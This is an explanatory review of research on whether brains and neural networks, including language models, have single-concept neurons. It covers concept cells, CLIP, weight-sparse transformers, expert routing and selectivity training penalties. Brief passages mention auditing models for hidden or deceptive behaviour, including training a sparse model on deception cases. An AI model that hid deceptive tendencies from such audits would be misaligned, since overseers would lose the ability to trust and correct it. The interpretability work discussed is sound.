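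Using recordings from monkeys performing a memory task, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and flexible behaviour, respond to nonlinear mixtures of task features. As *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, they showed that such responses give a population's code more dimensions. The dimensions are the numbers needed to specify every activity pattern the population produces, and each extra one increases the number of distinctions a linear readout can make. Stefano Fusi and colleagues developed the argument further in 2016.

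The benefit grows quickly with the number of variables. Two yes/no variables give four situations, which can be sorted into two groups in 16 ways. A linear readout from one unit per variable can produce 14 of them. With four variables, it can produce only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible ways, or less than 3%.

However, this is an argument against having only one unit per variable, and such mixing does not necessarily make neurons hard to read. A network with one unit for each of the 16 possible situations could make all 65,536 distinctions, and each unit would have a single meaning. The unit for "not bad" in the table also has a single meaning, but an experimenter who varied the two words separately would record it as mixed. The number of situations doubles with each new variable, though, so a large network cannot have a unit for each one.

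Evidence for nonlinear mixing in brains is uneven. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both regions. Random connections are one possible source of mixing, since a neuron wired at random to inputs for several variables will respond to some combination of them. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random connections explain only part of the mixing in their monkey data.

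Learning can also change how the brain represents a task. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, two monkeys learned a task with the same logic as the remarks above, in which a colour and a shape together determined whether they got a reward. The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons from the first session on and found that the neural code lost dimensions as the monkeys learned. One possible reason is that once the monkeys knew which combination mattered, their brains no longer needed to keep the others available.

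Language models need to process combinations of words, since the meaning of "not bad" depends on both words together. But they have many layers in which to compute the useful combinations, and training adjusts their connections over trillions of words. We should therefore expect neurons that respond to particular combinations more than neurons that respond to random mixtures of everything.

Small artificial networks show how much the result depends on training and on what counts as mixed. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, researchers simulated a reservoir network, whose internal connections are random and stay fixed, and found that 99.9% of its 1,000 units were mixed. Before checking the neurons, they used this result from the model to predict mixed neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region, of monkeys trained on the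 same task.

*A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* instead trained the internal connections of a network on a task where a cue determined whether colour or motion mattered. About 22% of its units responded to both the cue and the stimuli. The study also counted the 11% that responded to both red and green as mixed, though someone labelling the units might call those colour units.

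### Saving energy when firing cannot be negative

A neuron uses energy each time it fires, and its firing rate cannot be negative. Whittington and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, these two constraints are enough to make each neuron represent a single factor, such as an object's colour or its position.

Suppose two independent factors each vary evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that tracks only the first factor has to add 1 to keep its activity from going below zero. Another neuron might track 0.8 times the first factor minus 0.6 times the second. Its activity has the same variance, but it has to add 1.4 because the mixture falls to −1.4 when the first factor is −1 and the second is 1. The theory measures energy as average squared activity, which is 1.33 for the first neuron and 2.29, or 72% more, for the neuron that mixes the factors.

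The proof assumes that the factors are independent and that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. It also fixes the total variation in activity, because otherwise the optimal network would have no activity. A second theorem covers networks that never receive the factors directly and must reproduce mixtures of them. It assumes that the mixtures keep the factors at right angles and that the output weights have a fixed total size.

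As first published, the second theorem did not require the activity to be a weighted sum of the factors. In a later correction, the researchers show that the theorem fails without this condition. Their counterexample has four neurons. One is active when the sum of the two factors is positive, and another when the sum is negative. The other two respond to the difference in the same way. Only one neuron in each pair is active at a time, so none needs an added constant. All four neurons mix the factors, yet the network uses half the energy of the best code that satisfies the theorem.

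A network with a separate pair of neurons for each factor would use exactly as little energy as this mixed one. So in this example, once neurons can switch off, saving energy is no reason to prefer single-factor neurons.

In the researchers' simulations, even nonlinear networks often developed neurons that each represented a single factor. In networks with five hidden layers and distorted inputs, the early layers mixed factors and the later ones separated them. In simpler linear networks, neurons mixed factors again when the researchers removed either the energy penalties or the ban on negative activity.

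The factors also had to vary independently. One simulated animal had to keep track of its own position and of nearby objects. The network developed separate neurons for position and for objects when the objects moved between environments, but its position neurons became distorted around objects that always stayed in the same places. Both patterns resemble earlier recordings from rodents, which the researchers developed the theory to explain. They also offer it as a possible explanation for concept cells, which had already been discovered too.

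Large language models meet few of the theory's conditions. Concepts such as Paris and the Eiffel Tower are far from independent. Many models allow negative activations, and developers usually penalise large weights but not high activity. The theory also applies only if there is at least one neuron for each concept that the network reads out, whereas Llama 3.1 8B scores about 128,000 possible tokens from a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. If many of its MLP neurons have a single meaning, the theory probably doesn't explain why.

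### Holding several items at once

Jeffrey Bowers, who defended grandmother cells in 2009, later proposed a reason for brains to have them. If a network has to hold several words in the same units at once, their overlapping patterns become ambiguous, like the "ghost" items in the three-unit code. Bowers and colleagues call this the superposition catastrophe. Here, "superposition" refers to patterns that are active at the same time, not to the features that a network stores.

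In 2014 they tested the idea by training a recurrent network, which reuses the same units at every step, to hold several words at once. The network developed units that each stood for a single letter or word, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words together. They wanted to explain selective neurons that others had already found, but the experiment was still a real test because the network could have learned the task without such units.

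A transformer has an easier task because its MLPs process each token separately. In "Alice met Bob and Carol", it doesn't have to represent all three names in one pattern.

A model represents many things at the same token, including the language of the text, its topic, its tone and the likely next word. It can keep these apart by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so it doesn't need a neuron for each. The pressure to keep them apart predicts only that concepts that often occur together will tend not to share neurons, and the toy models of superposition predict the same without reference to the brain.

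### Person neurons in CLIP

The best-known artificial neurons that resemble concept cells are in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described neurons in the image-processing half of CLIP that each responded to a particular person or character in photographs, drawings and images of text. One responded to Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him and to the word "spider".

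Nobody on the team had predicted these neurons from the brain recordings. According to the article's credits, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov came across the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the images that most activated CLIP's neurons. Cammarata then drew the connection to neurons in the brain.

Some of CLIP's neurons resemble the brain's concept cells in many details. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a neuron for Donald Trump. The researchers labelled about 650 images by hand, and more than 90% of those that activated the neuron most strongly were related to Trump. Like many concept cells, these neurons also responded to associated people. The Trump neuron responded, more weakly, to his vice-president, Mike Pence. CLIP had no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but its neuron for *Friends* responded to her.

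The researchers sampled 50 neurons from one late layer. They found 38 interpretable and nine polysemantic with recognisable parts, and could not interpret the other three. But most of the people CLIP recognised had no neuron of their own. The model represented them with combinations of neurons, often ones for related people or topics. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined.

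CLIP and people plausibly face a shared pressure, since both have to connect a person's picture with the person's name. But a detector that responds to both the picture and the name may not distinguish a thing from its label. When the researchers wrote "iPod" several times across a photo of a meerkat, CLIP classified the photo as an iPod with 95.5% confidence.

Such neurons may develop without training on images. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) examined a language model trained only on text, which received images through a separate adapter. Some of its neurons responded to particular things in the images, and changing their activity could remove those things from the model's captions. The researchers already knew about CLIP's neurons. This result would be expected if the neurons stood for concepts the model had learned from text and the adapter translated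 images into a form the neurons could use.

### Do brains and networks have matching units?

Two networks can represent the same things as similar without having any matching units. If we plot each of a network's patterns of activity as a point, with one axis per unit, we can rotate all the points together without changing the distances between them. Each unit then responds to a mixture of what the original units responded to, but similar things are still close together.

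Many comparisons of brains and models ignore this difference. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, discusses the hypothesis that networks trained on large, varied data converge on the same representation of the world, as does the brain's visual system. Researchers dispute how far this holds. Even if brains and models represent the same distances between things, that would not show what their individual neurons represent.

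The same caution applies to some single-site brain recordings. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* used features from an image network to model responses in the human fusiform gyrus. In about 41% of the responsive recording channels on the left and 44% on the right, responses changed steadily along some direction in the network's feature space, such as from natural to artificial objects. The analysis combined many network features to find each direction, so the network need not have had a single unit matching that direction.

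Researchers can match each unit in one system to the most similar unit in another, then randomly rotate one system's axes and match again. If the original units were arbitrary, the rotation should make no difference to how well they match. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) used methods that test for non-arbitrary, or "privileged", axes and found that these agreed between different people, between different networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images.

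This is better evidence than CLIP's resemblance to the brain, because the researchers set out to test for agreement and could have found none. It also shows that networks can develop units like the brain's without a biological interest in faces or food.

The likely reason is the activation function, which gives a network a privileged basis. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether matching axes help performance. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the units of a reference network and others for avoiding a match. Those that matched were more accurate, especially when the reward applied to deeper layers. However, the measure of matching also counted agreement across the whole population of units, so some of the networks rewarded for avoiding a match may have done worse because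 they had to avoid useful information, whichever units held it.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues more generally that the demands of a task produce privileged axes. A harder task has fewer good solutions, so two systems that solve it are more likely to resemble each other. For example, image networks develop early-layer units tuned to edges at particular angles, much like cells in the primary visual cortex. If the theory is right, brains and models should be most alike where they perform the same difficult task. But the matching units would not necessarily each represent a concept that people can name.

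### The same test in language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the rotation test on 12 language models. They compared one of the models with the others and compared all 12 with brain scans of nine people who had read several hundred sentences. Their score was the correlation between matched units on sentences that they had not used for the matching.

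| Comparison | Original units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Between language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Model and brain, first set of sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Model and brain, second set of sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small, but the original units did better in all 12 models in both brain comparisons. They also usually did better at matching linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning was.

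The researchers then searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it matched better than the original units in every model on every comparison. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the units are neither arbitrary nor fully aligned across systems. Earlier research on vision and hearing had found units much closer to the best possible match, so those results correctly predicted the direction of the effect in language but not its size.

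One reason may be that language requires the same units to represent more kinds of information, since a single token can carry grammar, word meaning, topic and the thread of an argument. De Varda and colleagues note that the same regions of the brain's language network also seem to handle both word meanings and syntax. On that view, the language network would be a better guide to language models than the hippocampus, and we would expect a model's units to mix different kinds of information.

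The brain measurements are coarse, though, because each point in the scans, called a voxel, combines the activity of very many cells. A voxel could look mixed even if each of its cells responded to only one concept, or look selective because cells with similar roles sit next to each other.

The test used values from the model's residual stream, not the MLP neurons that other researchers have been labelling. These values have no activation function of their own, so it is surprising that they lined up at all. *Contravariance Theory* would not predict this, because its argument about single units relies on activation functions.

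Training appears to cause most of the effect. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models trained from different random starting points and found almost no advantage for the original units before training. The advantage grew at all five model sizes, mostly late in training. One suggested cause is Adam, a common training method that scales the update to each weight separately. If so, part of the models' likeness to the brain would come from a pressure that the brain doesn't share.

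A reader also needs fewer of the original units than rotated ones to find a property. This would make an auditor's work easier, but it doesn't mean each unit has one meaning. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit can carry more information about a property than a random direction would and still respond to several other things.

*Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* took a standard test that neuroscientists use to find brain regions that respond selectively to a category, such as faces, and applied it to 35 artificial networks. All the trained networks had units that passed, while the untrained ones had none. Across 515 pictures, the selective brain regions responded very similarly from one person to the next, but the responses of the networks' units differed systematically from those of the brain regions.

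Any comparison between a network and a brain that relies on a single test can miss differences between them. A unit in a network and a region in a brain can both be face-selective and still respond differently to most other pictures. Listing the things that a CLIP neuron and a concept cell both respond to could hide the same kind of difference.

### What the analogy predicts for larger models

If large models became more like the human medial temporal lobe as they grew, each input should activate a smaller share of their neurons, and each neuron should respond to fewer things. In the model families measured so far, the share of neurons needed per token falls with size, but the number needed rises, and nobody has shown that the neurons become more selective. Toy models also suggest that wider networks will have more specialised neurons, so a clear trend towards selectivity would not show that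 the brain is a better guide than toy models.

The rotation test could provide more direct evidence. If larger models were converging on units like the brain's, the gap between a model's original units and the best possible rotation should shrink as model size increases. The largest language model that de Varda and colleagues tested had about three billion parameters, far fewer than in the models that most worry safety auditors.

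## Do sparse connections or expert routing produce single-concept units, and at what cost?

Developers can change a model's structure so that its neurons have less opportunity to mix concepts. One way is to remove most of the connections between neurons. This has produced circuits a person can read in full, but only in small models and using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation. Another is to send each token through only a few parts of the model, as mixtures of experts do. Developers already build models this way to save computation, but the evidence that it produces single-concept neurons is much weaker.

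### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. Each MLP neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream, so training can spread a concept over many neurons without penalty. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which nearly all weights are zero. A neuron with only a few connections cannot collect a concept from many scattered pieces, so this constraint favors keeping each concept in one place.

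The OpenAI team trained small transformers to predict Python code. At each training step, a standard optimiser adjusted the weights. The procedure then kept a limited number of weights in each matrix, those furthest from zero, and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, for example, a matrix holding 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would keep only 0.9 and −0.7. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if the next update moved it far enough from zero to be among those kept.

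Models learned better when the limit on nonzero weights tightened gradually, so training began with all weights allowed to be nonzero and reached the final limit about halfway through. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also set a milder limit on activations, allowing a quarter to be nonzero at each point.

### Finding and testing a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or single numbers that a layer reads from the residual stream, and edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting the nodes.

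The search, called pruning, learns an on/off switch for every node and is set up to keep task error low with as few nodes on as possible. Nodes that are off stay at their average activation, as in Arora and colleagues' grammar test. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. When the researchers instead froze only the circuit's nodes, task performance became much worse, so the model did need them.

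One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and relies on two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is active for either kind of opening quote, while the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

An attention head then carries this information to the end of the text. A head gives each earlier token a key, which determines how much attention the token gets, and a value, which is what the head copies from it. Here, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type. A positive value makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

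The second neuron has two poles with related meanings, so it would count as readable by Cammarata's standard. But a node may have a clear role in this task and other roles elsewhere. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on the full range of training text and found that some had exactly one meaning and others did not. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them.

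Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This method should fail on long lists, because two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10 tokens.

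The researchers tested the full model on long nested lists, and it did fail. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers also fooled the sparse model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. These are the best tests in the study because the explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had yet seen, as an auditor would want it to.

However, the researchers took roughly a day to explain each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen these circuits because they looked simple. They also knew which task each circuit performed. They are optimistic that someone could find the quotation circuit without knowing its task, but doubt it for the bracket circuit, whose six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour usually wouldn't know the task in advance.

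### Are the small circuits real?

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted their training text about equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense models' circuits at every level of accuracy the researchers required.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories. He reports that the sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

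Drori then tested whether the circuits showed what the models really do. In one test, a nonsensical rule required the next word to be "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible task of choosing "she" or "he" took about ten nodes. Pruning can apparently create a circuit that the model never used, through the selection of nodes to switch off.

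Another test used sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The full model usually matched the pronoun to the first name. Drori pruned it using only sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required accuracy, and many of these produced circuits that used the second name. When both names had the same gender, such circuits were almost always wrong, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time, so an auditor who trusted one of them would have misunderstood the model.

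Drori's method set unused nodes to zero, while the original set them to their average value. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training, and wants researchers to check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a better pruning method. A reply to the post suggests having an adversary choose which unused nodes to switch off, so that a circuit cannot depend on a convenient combination of switched-off nodes. The bracket circuit is less vulnerable to Drori's criticism because it predicted the full model's mistakes.

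### The price of sparse weights

Making a model's weights sparser while keeping its total size fixed gives it smaller circuits but worse predictions. When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits got smaller. Widening left each neuron with fewer connections on average. For example, if a model with a million connections grew from 10,000 neurons to 100,000, the average would fall from 100 connections per neuron to ten.

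This has not yet led to large readable models. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) still lists this as a challenge. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has at least a hundred times as many weights.

The larger obstacle is computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If costs rose in proportion, matching a dense model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion, and running the sparse model would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much.

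Part of the reason is the design of AI chips, which get most of their speed from multiplying large blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way and only about 60 trillion otherwise. The nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered irregularly, so the blocks would consist mostly of zeros. Training also wastes computation on "dead" neurons that are never active. Better software and training methods could reduce these inefficiencies, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never use hardware as efficiently as dense ones. They do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

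The researchers hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and to look for the same kinds of circuit in dense models. Producing a readable model for people to use is not their main aim. A later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a downside the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

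### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which convert one model's activations into the other's. There is a bridge before each attention block and each MLP.

Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also requires hybrids, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, to match the dense model's output. Without this second requirement, the two models might have similar activations but use them differently.

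The researchers tried bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that indicated whether the opening quote was single or double. They gave the model text with a double quote, changed the channel as if the quote were single, and used the bridges to translate the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon also worked, but more weakly. The researchers picked both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

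With bridges, the single-concept units are still in the sparse model, not the dense one, just as a sparse autoencoder's features are in a second network. The sparse model's advantage over the autoencoder is that the connections between its units are also sparse, so an auditor could follow a computation from one unit to the next.

Training a sparse model to imitate everything a frontier model does would take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals. This might help explain known kinds of deception, but it would be less useful for showing that a model has no deceptive tendencies, because the sparse model would have learned only from cases someone thought to include.

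### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) starts with individual weights and examines when each one matters. Most circuit studies start with a task and look for the parts that perform it.

Researchers set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short piece of code. A typical rule is "the current token is a number".

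To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. The rule passed only if this repaired at least 75% of the damage to the model's predictions, and if restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply repaired no more than 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that applied to every token would repair all the damage without explaining anything. The researchers then tested the best rule for each weight on ten new samples of text.

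| Model | Weights | Pass on the original text | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Python code | Sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, simple stories | Sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, simple stories | Dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | Dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which learned from the same stories. The sparse model's percentage was more than six times as high as the other's. In Pythia-70m, 12% of the weights seemed to have an explanation on the original text, but nearly all of those explanations failed when retested on new text.

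A single weight usually has less effect in a dense model, because so many others contribute to the same result. A weight with a clear role might therefore fail the test because its effect is hard to measure. This does not explain the whole difference, since the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model did not pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zeros, which make up about 99% of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model, when they say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. Knowing that a connection is absent is useful, but counting the zeros makes the model sound much better understood than it is.

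The true share of explainable weights may be higher, because the rules could describe only a token and its close neighbours. A weight that mattered whenever the text referred to a person would probably not count as explainable. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Explaining a neuron's weights can reveal structure that its label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model is active mainly for numbers, so "numbers" is a fair label. It has nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule, and several of the rules distinguish numbers with one, two or three digits, which shows the kinds of number the neuron combines.

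### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts has dense weights, but its router picks only a few experts in each layer for each token. The layer adds their outputs, counting experts with higher router scores more heavily. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.

Developers adopted expert routing because a model that uses it performs like a large model but costs about as much to run as a smaller one. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, found that the ten leading models with public designs all used it. If expert routing also produced single-concept neurons, auditors would get them without any loss of capability.

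Expert routing might produce single-concept units because if the router sends chemistry to one expert and poetry to another, the two subjects do not have to share neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested this idea with probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a concept from a model's activations.

A one-neuron probe is a classifier that uses the activation of a single neuron. To build one for LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents, the researchers collected tokens from LaTeX and from other text. They picked the neuron whose average activation differed most between the two groups, trained the probe to separate the groups, and tested it on tokens not used in training. If the probe works well, one neuron is enough to detect the concept. If probes that use up to 64 neurons do much better, the concept is probably spread over several.

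Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, in 12 models. For each concept, they reported the score from the best layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert. A single neuron from an expert often did almost as well as many neurons, while single neurons in dense models did noticeably worse.

OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses one billion of its seven billion parameters per token, scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Mixtures that used a smaller share of their experts also tended to score higher. For example, Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about one-sixteenth. Herbst and colleagues suggest that the trend towards more experts, with fewer active for each token, is making models more monosemantic.

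### Does the router deserve the credit?

The main objection is that Herbst and colleagues tested an expert's neurons only on tokens the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting, as they acknowledge. The clustering experiment by inneratom-ai suggests that sorting alone can produce much of a neuron's apparent selectivity.

Such a neuron arguably does have a single meaning in the working model, because it never receives the tokens that would reveal another. That may be good enough for explaining ordinary outputs. But the neuron's selectivity depends on the router, which could send it different tokens after further training or when given an unusual input. An auditor would therefore have to check the router as well as the neuron.

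The filtering may also have made the scores misleading. The researchers used an F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true examples it finds. They began with equal numbers of examples and non-examples, then removed the tokens that the router had sent to other experts. If 95% of the tokens left for one expert were LaTeX, and nobody rebalanced them, a probe that always predicted "LaTeX" would score 0.97 without using the neuron. Reporting only the best expert would favour such cases. Mixtures also have many more experts than dense models have layers, which gives them more chances to score high by luck.

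Neurons within an expert also specialise, beyond the sorting done by the router. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked at which neurons mattered most for different subject areas. If the router alone were responsible for specialisation, the most important neurons within an expert should be the same for every subject. Instead, they differed considerably between subjects, even within experts used for both. However, a neuron can be important for one subject without having a single meaning.

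### Experts and paths as units

Herbst and colleagues also asked whether a whole expert could serve as a readable unit. They had a language model label hundreds of experts from the 20 passages where each expert contributed most. Another model then used each label to pick out passages where that expert was active, and most labels scored above 0.8. The labels usually described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. One expert dealt with the administrative geography of Iran.

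Ye and colleagues reach a different conclusion after studying six mixture-of-experts models. They regard individual experts as polysemantic and argue that the readable unit is a token's path, the sequence of experts it visits in successive layers. In one model, for example, the colon took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or labelled a variable in Python. In another, the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning shared a path.

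The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because labels based on an expert's 20 strongest contributions may leave out much of what the expert usually does. Labels based on a neuron's strongest activations can have the same problem.

Clear meanings are also less surprising in paths because there are so many paths. The main analysis followed tokens through nine layers of a model with 32 experts each, counting only the top-scoring expert in each layer. That allows about 35 trillion paths, so two tokens that share one must already be similar in many ways. A path is also a combination of choices across layers, not a single unit. It is more like the patterns in the ten-unit code than a concept cell, although an auditor could still find it useful.

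### Smaller circuits, readable weights and single-concept neurons

A model can have small circuits without single-concept neurons, so not every success with sparsity is evidence for them. Gao and colleagues found that even in their sparse models, several nodes often shared a concept and also had other functions, especially on harder tasks. Conversely, a model could have neurons that each represent one concept and still need hundreds of thousands of them for each token.

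The clearest evidence for readable neurons in a sparse model comes from limiting how many neurons can be active, rather than how many connections they have. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) did this in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Short descriptions of the model's neurons predicted with 87% accuracy when they would be active, compared with 61% for a dense model of equal ability and 50% for guessing.

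| Result | Evidence | Size of model | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller circuits | About one-sixteenth as many edges | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Pruning can invent circuits |
| Readable weights | 10–15% of nonzero weights, against 1.5% or less in dense models | Small models of code and stories | Most nonzero weights remain unexplained |
| Single-concept neurons, from limits on activity | 87% accuracy, against 61% | Five layers | Very simple training text |
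| Single-concept neurons, from expert routing | Better one-neuron probes for 58 concepts | Tens of billions of parameters | The router sorts the tokens first |

Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with expert routing. Each token would then use only some of the nonzero weights, which might let a model have many more of them without mixing concepts again. The combination might also need less compute, because the computer could skip whole experts instead of searching for scattered zeros.

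## Do training penalties or labelled concepts produce single-concept units, and at what cost?

Developers can also leave a model's structure almost unchanged and either reward it during training for having readable neurons or change how the neurons fire. Some of these methods make neurons look more readable with little loss of capability. However, training can only reward a measure of whether each neuron has a single meaning, and a network's score can improve while its neurons still represent several concepts or while other features move somewhere harder to see. Developers can instead assign meanings to units in advance, but then they have to decide how to handle everything the labels don't cover.

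### Rewarding units for preferring one class

The most direct experiment comes from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They worked with image classifiers and gave each unit a class selectivity index:

index = (highest class mean − mean of the others) ÷ (highest class mean + mean of the others)

A class mean is the unit's average activity over all pictures of one class, such as dogs. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. The researchers then added the average index to the quantity that training minimises:

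loss = classification error − α × average index

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. The output layer was exempt because its units have to be selective for the network to classify inputs.

With α at zero, the network ResNet18 correctly classified 51.6% of the test pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a standard image collection. Its units had an average index of 0.35, which corresponds to a unit responding about twice as strongly to one class as to the others. Penalising selectivity lowered the index to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. Even when the index had fallen to 0.12, accuracy was no worse than with α at zero. Rewarding selectivity raised the index but lowered accuracy, even with the smallest reward the researchers tried, and a strong reward cut accuracy to about 25%.

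A network could satisfy the penalty and stay selective by rotating its selectivity from single units into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity index. These combinations also became less selective, so the penalty had not simply moved the selectivity into them.

The result counts against units that stand for output classes, but the index is a poor measure of whether a unit has a single meaning. Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes, four of which are furry animals. A unit that responds equally to those four and to nothing else has one meaning, "fur". Its highest class mean is 1 and the mean of the others is 3/9, so its index is 0.5. A unit that responds equally to frogs and trucks, and to nothing else, has a higher index, 0.8, even though it has two unrelated meanings.

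Rewarding a network for scoring higher on the index therefore pushes it to replace one fur unit with separate units for categories such as furry cats and furry dogs, so what it learns about fur on cats no longer carries over to dogs. This weakness of localist codes may explain much of the lost accuracy. The experiments covered only small image classifiers.

### Rewarding similar inputs instead

A newer method judges a unit by how alike the pictures that activate it are. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, use a score that averages over every pair of pictures:

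score = sum of (aₙ × aₘ × similarity of pictures n and m) ÷ sum of (aₙ × aₘ)

Here aₙ is the unit's activity for picture n, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A separate, fixed image model supplies the similarities.

Suppose two pictures of the same animal or object have a similarity of 0.9, a dog and a cat have 0.6, and a frog and a truck have 0.1. A unit that responds fully to two dogs and two cats scores 0.7, while one that responds fully to two frogs and two trucks scores 0.37. The class selectivity index instead ranked the frog-and-truck unit above the fur unit.

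Comparing every pair is slow, since 65,536 pictures make more than two billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a shortcut that gives exactly the same answer. They represent each picture as a list of numbers, multiply each list by the unit's activity for that picture and add the lists together. They then square the length of the total, subtract each picture's comparison with itself and halve the result, which gives the combined contribution of all the pairs. For 65,536 pictures, this took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes, which made it fast enough to use during training.

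When they added this reward while fine-tuning two existing image models, accuracy on ImageNet, a larger picture collection, rose by up to 0.6%. They also used it to train sparse autoencoders. In the best case, the share of a feature's activating pictures that belonged to its main class rose from 15% to 72%.

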